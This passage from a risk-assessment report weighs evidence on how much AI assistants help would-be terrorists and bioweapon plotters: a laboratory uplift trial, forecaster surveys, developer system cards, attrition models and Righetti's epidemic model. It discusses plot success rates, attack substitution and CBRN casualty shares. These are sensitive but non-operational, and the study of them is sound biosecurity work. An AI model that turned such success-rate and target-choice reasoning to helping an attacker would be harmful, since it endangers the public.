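- *Acquisition.* Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a list, whereas most individuals in START's data who sought biological agents failed to get them.
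- *Secrecy.* Nobody had to hide anything, and a failed attempt cost only time.
- *Use.* The tasks ended in the laboratory. Participants also completed them separately and never had to join them into one continuous project, so success at all of them does not show that someone could have done the whole job.

These omissions mean that 6.6 per cent is almost certainly too high a baseline for a real plot by a novice. Their effect on the ratio between the two groups is harder to guess, because an assistant might help more with planning a purchase than with laboratory work, or its advice might lead a careless plotter to contact a watchful supplier.

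Other features of the trial could have made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined user. Participants could consult the models only during sessions, had four hours of training in using them, and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo continued its biological work on and off for about three years. On the other hand, the models' safety filters were off, and an ordinary user would have to get past them.

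### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The result surprised people because the models had already beaten human experts on many written tests of biology. One explanation is that the tasks required practical skill of the kind Kenney calls métis. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better on the first core task. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

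The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice and novices could not tell. For the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and for RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the planning stage of one core task, a stage participants could complete entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 were recorded in the trial as requesting the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

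This makes the hands-on part look easier, because 12 successes out of 56 is 21 per cent, whereas 12 out of 29 is 41 per cent. Even so, more than half of the 29 failed. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 per cent) would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory.

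Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial might show a larger effect. Forecasts depend heavily on whether bad advice or a lack of hands-on skill caused more of the failures, since better models can quickly remove bad advice but may do much less to make up for a lack of skill. Active Site says it intends to repeat the method and extend it to other skills and more experienced people. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

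AI already helps novices substantially with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On a test of longer tasks, however, the two groups scored about the same (53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without). Real projects are more like long tasks than quiz questions, so the fourfold gain on questions doesn't imply a similar gain in the chance of completing a plot.

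### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the respondents were 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were too high for both groups of participants:

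| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it is to learn. Biosecurity experts fell between the virologists and the superforecasters. But the virologists' forecasts implied the smallest benefit from AI, a ratio close to the researchers' pooled estimate of 1.4. Superforecasters are probably the best group to ask how hard laboratory work is for novices. It is less clear which group best predicts how much AI helps, and with only 17 virologists the comparison is noisy.

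The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and 9 raised theirs, although they also write that most forecasters lowered their estimates. Among the 15 whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

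Such a small change is reasonable, since the trial left out so much and could have missed a doubling. It is also much smaller than the disagreement between respondents. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, while another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 per cent or more. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so part of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

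Respondents said that if a future trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, their median forecast of the risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus only about double the risk. One reason is that the question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, and better-equipped novices would not make accidents in existing laboratories more likely. Suppose that accidents and people who are already skilled accounted for 0.2 points of the 0.3 per cent, and novices for 0.1. Multiplying the novices' share by five brings the total to 0.7 per cent. Multiplying it by ten brings the total to 1.2 per cent, close to the 1.3 per cent that respondents forecast for a trial in which half the participants succeeded. Nobody in the survey proposed this split, but it shows that the forecasts are consistent with one another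 if AI mainly affects a minority of the risk.

The median forecaster expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with new models in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and the 2026 figure in particular now looks low.

In an earlier survey by the institute, forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters in 2025. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most respondents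 thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 per cent. Yet the later survey, which began after o3's result was known, again produced a median of 0.3 per cent. The respondents were a different mix of people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the result suggests that people's predictions of how much more they would worry if AI could do something are a poor guide to how worried they are once it can. The gap may be partly reasonable, because a high test score seems more alarming when it is years away than when it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed. People may also have realised that the test measured less than they had assumed.

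The most important forecasts in both surveys, those of epidemic risk, are the hardest to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86 per cent if the true risk were 1.5 per cent a year and 97 per cent if it were 0.3 per cent, so a decade without one would be little help in telling the two apart. The trial forecasts can be scored, but skill at predicting what students will manage in a laboratory is only weak evidence of skill at predicting epidemics.

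In the 2025 survey, experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if models were also better protected against misuse and companies selling made-to-order DNA were legally required to screen orders and customers.

### What developers conclude about newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. The newest public evidence comes from the safety reports ("system cards") that AI companies publish with each model release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, assesses the model against two thresholds. The lower one is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists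 whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. The company therefore cautiously assumes that Opus 5 does, partly because it is more capable than earlier models for which the company made the same assumption. Because the company applies the matching safeguards, a precise answer matters less to its decision, but it still matters a great deal to forecasters. A cautious assumption is a sensible basis for safeguards, but using it as an estimate of uplift would build that caution into the forecast.

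Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the fullest recent account of the evidence. The model differs only modestly from Opus 5.5 in this field. Experts worked with it and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning that it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

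The finding most relevant to lone attackers is that users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The model's answers tended to be too optimistic at first and to understate practical obstacles until someone challenged them. If that is right, an assistant would help a half-trained attacker more than a complete beginner. Two of Anthropic's judgements from June 2026 point the same way. Anthropic considered the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who lack the ability to develop such weapons, and was less certain about those with expertise. It thought that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

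The human tests reported for Mythos 5.1 had no control group working without the model, so the scores record what experts thought of its help. In one exercise with a beneficial aim, teams of general biologists using the model did almost as well as teams that included specialists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, though the laboratory trial showed that people's impressions of AI can drift far in either direction. Anthropic also says it may skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier, so a new release may not come with new measurements.

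In November 2026 Anthropic judged that another model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### No trial of conventional attacks

No public trial appears to have measured how much an AI assistant helps with a shooting, stabbing, vehicle attack or bombing. Existing trials and thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons because those could cause a catastrophe, although attackers very rarely use them. The closest evidence on conventional attacks is Tech Against Terrorism's test of chatbots, which did not ask anyone to use the answers.

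The ratio from the laboratory cannot be applied to real attacks, because the laboratory left far more room for improvement. Only 6.6 per cent of novices completed the core tasks without AI, so perfect help could in principle have multiplied success by 15. Of the 22 American jihadist plots that nobody interrupted, 16 had at least some success, so perfect help could have multiplied that number by 1.4 at most.

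Bombing is the exception, because nearly all the lone actors' explosives attacks in the RUSI data killed nobody, so greater skill might make such attacks much deadlier. A trial could not ethically ask volunteers to build bombs. Researchers could instead use harmless practical projects, much as Hong and colleagues used low-risk material in place of a dangerous virus, and test whether people working alone finish more of them with an AI assistant. Such a trial would leave out fear, secrecy and the willingness to kill, and the researchers would have to argue that the harmless projects were hard in the same way as bomb-making.

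## From the historical baseline to a forecast

With no trial of conventional attacks to rely on, a forecaster has to start from what happened to past plots and ask which losses an AI assistant could have prevented. A simple model of plot attrition needs three quantities:

**successes = attempts × (1 − share foiled) × (1 − share failing if not foiled)**

The American jihadist plots that START coded provide all three. Other people foiled 99 of the 121 plots at least in part, and 6 of the remaining 22 failed outright, which leaves 16 successes. If an AI assistant had prevented all six failures and changed nothing else, there would have been 22 successes, so removing every competence failure raises the number of successes by at most about 38 per cent.

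Small changes in the share foiled matter a great deal by comparison:

| Share foiled | Successes if 6 in 22 still fail | Successes if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 19.4 | 26.6 |
| 82% (actual) | 16 | 22 |
| 85% | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| 87% | 11.4 | 15.7 |

If police responded to more capable plotters by foiling 85 per cent of plots instead of 82, the gain in successful attacks would shrink from 38 per cent to 13, and at 87 per cent it would disappear. Small changes matter this much because only 18 plots in every 100 get past the police, so stopping three more removes a sixth of them. If policing weakened so that only 78 per cent were foiled, and none of the remaining plots failed, successes would be 66 per cent above the actual number.

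The 38 per cent gain is uncertain even as a maximum. START counts changes of mind as failures, and better know-how might not prevent those. If the six failures divide as Dahl's unsuccessful plots did, about four were failures of execution and the gain falls to roughly 25 per cent. Six failures out of 22 is also compatible with an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 13 to 48 per cent, which puts the maximum gain between 15 and 93 per cent. The model also counts nine plots as foiled even though they partly succeeded before someone stopped them. Counting those as successes gives 25 successes, which would rise to 31 if the six failures had succeeded, a gain of 24 per cent.

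The choice of reference class matters more than any of these adjustments. For any set of plots, the most that perfect help can do is multiply successes by 1/(1 − share failing if not foiled):

| Plots that nobody foiled | Failed | Perfect help multiplies successes by |
|---|---|---|
| Jihadist attacks in the EU, 2023–2025 (Europol) | 0 of 20 | 1.0 |
| American jihadist plots, 1993–2017 (START) | 6 of 22 | 1.4 |
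| Jihadist incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010 (Jordan) | 19 of 22 | 7.3 |

Jordan's stricter standard of success explains part of the spread, and the choice of weapon probably explains much of the rest. A forecast about knife attacks should use a baseline near the top of the table, and a forecast about bombings should use one nearer the bottom.

### What the model assumes

The model describes the past exactly because its second share covers only the plots that nobody foiled. A forecaster who changes one number and holds the others fixed, as in the calculation of the 38 per cent, assumes that the numbers are independent.

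Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling. They note that most current models of AI risk assume independence, usually without justifying it. The number of possible correlations grows quickly with the size of the model, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten. The attrition model has only three pairs, but all of them plausibly matter.

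A forecast can underestimate AI uplift if it ignores that the plotters most likely to be foiled may also be the most likely to fail when they are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 plotters are careful and half are careless. Police foil 70 per cent of the careful plotters, and 10 per cent of the rest fail. For the careless plotters, the figures are 94 and 60 per cent. The careful plotters then produce 13.5 successes and the careless 1.2, or 14.7 in all. A researcher who could not tell the groups apart would see that police foiled 82 per cent of plots and that 18 per cent of the others failed, and would conclude that perfect help could raise successes by 22 per cent at most. But help that made every careless plotter careful would produce 27 successes, an increase of 84 per cent, because police would foil fewer plots. To do this, an AI assistant would have to improve people's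 judgement and secrecy, not just supply technical knowledge, and their conversations with it might expose them instead.

The number of attempts could also affect the share foiled, because police have limited time. If they could foil only 99 plots however many there were, a tenth more plots would raise successes from 16 to about 25. This case is extreme, since police can hire people and set priorities, but it shows how much a forecast depends on assuming that the share foiled stays the same as the number of plots grows.

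Finally, the extra plotters may be less able than the existing ones. Suppose that the number of plots rose by half, that police foiled the same share of the new plots, and that the new plotters failed twice as often as START's. They would add about 5 successes to the original 16, almost as many as removing every failure among the existing plotters would add.

### More attackers and harder weapons

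Harm could rise by more than 38 per cent, because that figure leaves out new attackers, new methods and changes in severity. If attempts rose by 38 per cent with no improvement in skill, successes would also rise to 22. If attempts rose by half and none failed, successes would double.

Substitution is harder to put into a single number. The failure rate in START's data covers only the weapons that plotters chose, and attackers tend to avoid methods they think are beyond them. Righetti points out that someone who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success, is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20 per cent chance. An AI assistant that changed those expectations could move people towards weapons that hardly appear in the records.

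Suppose a simple attack works 70 per cent of the time if nobody foils it, and kills two people on average when it works. A complex attack works 5 per cent of the time and kills 20. The simple attack has the higher expected toll, 1.4 deaths against 1.0. If help raises the complex attack's chance of working to 15 per cent, its expected toll rises to 3.0, and an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would have reason to switch.

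If 100 attackers all switched, successes would fall from 70 to 15 while deaths rose from 140 to 300. Anyone who followed only the success rate would think attackers were becoming less competent.

Detection could reverse this result, because complex plots usually take longer to prepare. If police foiled 75 per cent of the simple plots and 90 per cent of the complex ones, 100 simple plots would kill 35 people and 100 complex plots would kill 30. In that case, an assistant that drew attackers towards complex plots could save lives by giving the police more to notice. Which effect is larger depends on whether the assistant's help shortens the preparation as well as making the attack more likely to work.

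There is little evidence on how often attackers switch weapons. Righetti found about two people with science degrees in thirty years whose plots suggested they might have turned to an epidemic weapon if they could have got one. Some plotters would never switch to one, whatever help they had, because they want to hit a particular target or avoid harming people they regard as their own.

Researchers have tried to estimate the same kind of movement in cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack and separates three kinds of uplift. "Efficacy uplift" is a higher chance that an attack works, "volume uplift" is more attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of criminals who attacked small firms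 but hardly changed the number who attacked large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, more attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones. These model results rest on estimates by simulated experts, so they are weak evidence of how real criminals behave, but they show why a forecast should estimate attackers' choice of target separately from their skill.

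### Rare and very deadly attacks

Changes in severity can outweigh everything else because a few attacks cause many of the deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of every 1,000 successful attacks, 999 kill one person each on average and one kills 1,000, for a total of 1,999 deaths. If three in 1,000 were that deadly instead of one, deaths would roughly double to 3,997 without any change in the number of attacks. A 38 per cent rise in the number of attacks would add about 760 deaths, as would a rise in the share of very deadly attacks from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570.

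Observers would probably miss the change. The chance that none of 100 successful attacks would be very deadly is 90 per cent before the change and 74 per cent after it. START recorded 16 uninterrupted successes in nearly 25 years, so it would take generations to collect enough data to detect the change.

Nobody knows whether AI will shift severity in this way. For AI systems that can carry out tasks, Kempkey and colleagues rate an increase in severity as a "realistic possibility", a step below their rating for attempts and success. But a small increase in severity could add more deaths than a larger increase in attempts or success.

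CBRN weapons are where such a shift would matter most, and past plots offer few cases to measure it against. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, draw on a database of such plots known as POICN. They count only plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent:

| Type of plot | Plots | Agent used | At least 100 casualties |
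|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Gupta and colleagues use these shares as thresholds in one of their tests, which measures whether a model's help is reliable. Experts rate the plans that volunteers write with a model, and the model crosses the threshold if the plans' estimated chance of success exceeds the historical share. For nuclear weapons, they set the threshold at 17 per cent, based on a different record in which the authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or transfers.

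This makes the test concrete, but the bar reflects how well attackers did in the past and is not directly tied to uplift, which the study measures separately by comparing people with and without the model. The bar is highest for chemical weapons, where attackers have succeeded most often. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1 to 20 per cent would make a large difference and still fall below it. The bars for mass casualties have even less support, because no biological or radiological plot reached 100 casualties. For biological plots the study uses 4 per cent, the share that caused at least ten casualties, and calls this a reasonable upper bound. This happens to be about the highest plausible true rate, given that none of the 89 plots reached 100 casualties. For radiological plots it uses 2 per cent, but none in 42 plots is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per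 cent.

### Righetti's model of epidemic attacks

An epidemic that a lone attacker started on purpose would be the extreme case of a rare and deadly attack. No such epidemic has ever happened, so no success rate exists to start from. Righetti's 2025 model multiplies six quantities instead and takes most of them from events that resemble each part of the problem:

- *Number of people*. Righetti counted people with enough money to make an attempt, in three groups: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The counts scale up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world.
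- *Laboratory success*. This is the share who could make a known virus in a proper laboratory with nobody interfering. The sources are a survey of experts and forecasters, an earlier published estimate and error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.
- *Operational success*. This is the share of those people who would also succeed outside such ideal conditions. Righetti compared CBRN plots and lone attackers' leakage with more distant cases. Two of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War at least injured the target, which served as a lower bound. Eighteen of 23 well-known heists succeeded, which served as an upper one.
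- *Willingness*. This is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year. Righetti started from past CBRN cases and from rarer forms of violence, including attempts on presidents' lives.
- *Escalation*. This is the chance that a release would go on to kill at least 10,000 people. Righetti put it at about 20 per cent, mainly after private conversations with experts.
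- *Deaths*. Records of natural epidemics since 1600 suggested an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

The laboratory estimate accounts for how long plotters persist. Righetti judged that about half of plotters give up each time the required effort doubles, so that of those who put in one month, 32 per cent would last three months and 8 per cent a year. The evidence included bomb plots, with studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership as a check. On the surveyed experts' figures, about 63 per cent of the expected laboratory successes among science graduates would come from people who persisted for a year or more. To add many more successes, an AI assistant would therefore have to speed up the learning of people who give up within a few months.

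The central scenario assumes two future findings. A trial shows that AI lets an extra ten in every 100 science graduates complete the laboratory work, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans that AI helps them write as satisfactory. The trial of 153 novices found nothing close to the first of these, so the scenario is a conditional forecast and not a description of today's models. The table gives Righetti's best estimates, with a second figure where the scenario changes them, and a final row that multiplies them together:

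| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

The attacks in the last row total 7.7 per 1,000 years without AI and 56.4 with it. If a fifth of them escalate, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every estimate, give 0.15 per cent without AI (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) and about 1.0 per cent with it (0.15 to 13).

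The summary tables in Righetti's report label the operational figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The main text defines them as success rates, and only that definition reproduces the results.

In the last row of the table, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of expected attacks without AI, although science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, science graduates account for about 60 per cent. Their rate of laboratory success could rise elevenfold, whereas few plotters with guns fail for lack of skill, so this model yields a sevenfold increase while START's plots allow at most a 1.4-fold increase.

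Part of the increase comes from willingness, which Righetti doubled for everyone without a biology doctorate, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Without that change, the annual chance would be 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. For science graduates, Righetti also raised laboratory success and willingness separately. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only laboratory success rose to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when only willingness rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000. Laboratory trials measure only skill, so they cannot detect this interaction.

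Across many simulations, Righetti's median estimate is 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. These medians understate expected harm, which is an average, because a few simulations produce enormous tolls. If the results are lognormally distributed, the range Righetti reports implies an average of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI. In a further scenario, Righetti assumes that AI also makes the epidemics worse. The annual chance rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but the median estimate increases from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths.

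### How far to trust such models

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and made their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 per cent a year without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, close to Righetti's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eleven had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and some gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

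Critics of quantified terrorism forecasts object that precise numbers make guesses look authoritative. The objection is reasonable here, since Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The reviewers' ranges also widened as they moved through the model, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a hundred for epidemic risk and a factor of a thousand for deaths. People who believe the low end would want very different policies from those who believe the high end.

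The usual answer is that an explicit guess is easier to correct than a hidden one. Murray and colleagues make this case for their own model, but also advise against using its exact numbers for decisions. In Righetti's report, for example, one passage raises the operational success rate for novices to 50 per cent, but the calculations use 26 per cent. Using 50 per cent raises the result without AI only from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, but raises the result with AI from 1.1 to about 2 per cent. The discrepancy barely changes the estimate of today's risk but nearly doubles the forecast, which a purely verbal assessment would not have revealed.

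Willingness is the weakest estimate, because public records miss many of the people who intend to attack. For one poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts thought more than ten people a year intended to use it, over thirty times as many. Righetti doubts that further research will narrow the estimate much, though government agencies with private records may do better.

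A different objection is that such models understate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments which count on tacit knowledge to stop attackers may create "a false sense of security". One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Anders Breivik, who made an explosive by himself. His case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult skills without a teacher, but not how often this happens, and he was a rare exception in the RUSI database. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses.

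Reviewers also persuaded Righetti to allow for correlation between stages. Someone who has mastered difficult laboratory work is probably more capable or persistent than average, and so more likely to succeed at the other stages. Righetti therefore estimated the chance of operational success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, and raised it accordingly. Righetti relied on judgement for this adjustment because no data show how strong the link is.

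Estimates of uplift for one kind of attacker may not apply to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can act on the same information because they have the skills and equipment to use it. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a higher level, but a small improvement could still matter more in absolute terms. The review also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. Multiplying Righetti's baseline by the fourfold gain that novices achieved on written questions would make this mistake.

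Most models also leave out how defenders respond. Righetti's scenario assumes no new safeguards because it is meant to help people judge whether safeguards are worth having. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' adaptation partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. These are reasonable ways to measure a danger, but they don't forecast what will happen.

Multiplying a baseline also fails when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the forecaster has to guess an absolute number. Righetti avoided this problem by using rates from related events, but choosing those events also involves guesswork.

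### When the baseline already includes AI users

All these calculations compare a world with AI to a world without it, and the world without AI is becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that attackers will use AI in ways that nobody records, so data on attacks without it will become scarce. Estimates of uplift would then have no reliable baseline, and researchers might be able to measure uplift only in trials with recruited participants.

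A baseline that already includes AI users can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes its users 50 per cent more likely to succeed, and that 40 per cent of plotters use it when a researcher collects the baseline. The observed success rate is then already 20 per cent above the rate without AI. If use later rises to 80 per cent, the success rate will be 40 per cent above the rate without AI, but the researcher will see an increase of only 17 per cent and conclude that AI matters little. A forecaster who multiplies the same baseline by 1.5 to predict the success rate when everyone uses AI will overestimate it by 20 per cent.

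Murray and colleagues dealt with this by using older data to describe a world without useful AI. Most of their figures on cybercrime cover the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. To support the claim that AI made little difference then, they cite scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent by late 2025.

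Using older data introduces other errors, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Criminals change their methods quickly, and ransom payments and losses vary widely from year to year. A forecaster who uses a clean but old baseline may attribute to AI a change that came from policing, fashion or the economy.

This trade-off is worse for terrorism data because attacks are so much rarer. START's plots and the Global Terrorism Database include no chatbot users, but they also predate the recent wave of teenage suspects, and some of the plots predate the FBI's focus on prevention. Europol's counts for 2023 to 2025 cover today's attackers, but an unknown number of them used AI. A forecaster could shorten the gap by using only the last few years before ChatGPT, but that would leave only a handful of uninterrupted American plots.

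Estimating what AI has changed requires a baseline from before chatbots, corrected for other trends. A forecast of next year's attacks should instead start from recent data, which already reflect current AI use, and add only the effect of new users and better models. Righetti's baseline doesn't fit either purpose well, because it uses historical cases for willingness and operational success but takes laboratory success partly from experts surveyed in 2025, who may already have had current AI models in mind.

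Trials avoid the problem, but less well as more people use AI every day. Even if researchers keep participants from using a chatbot during the trial, participants still have whatever they learned from one beforehand.
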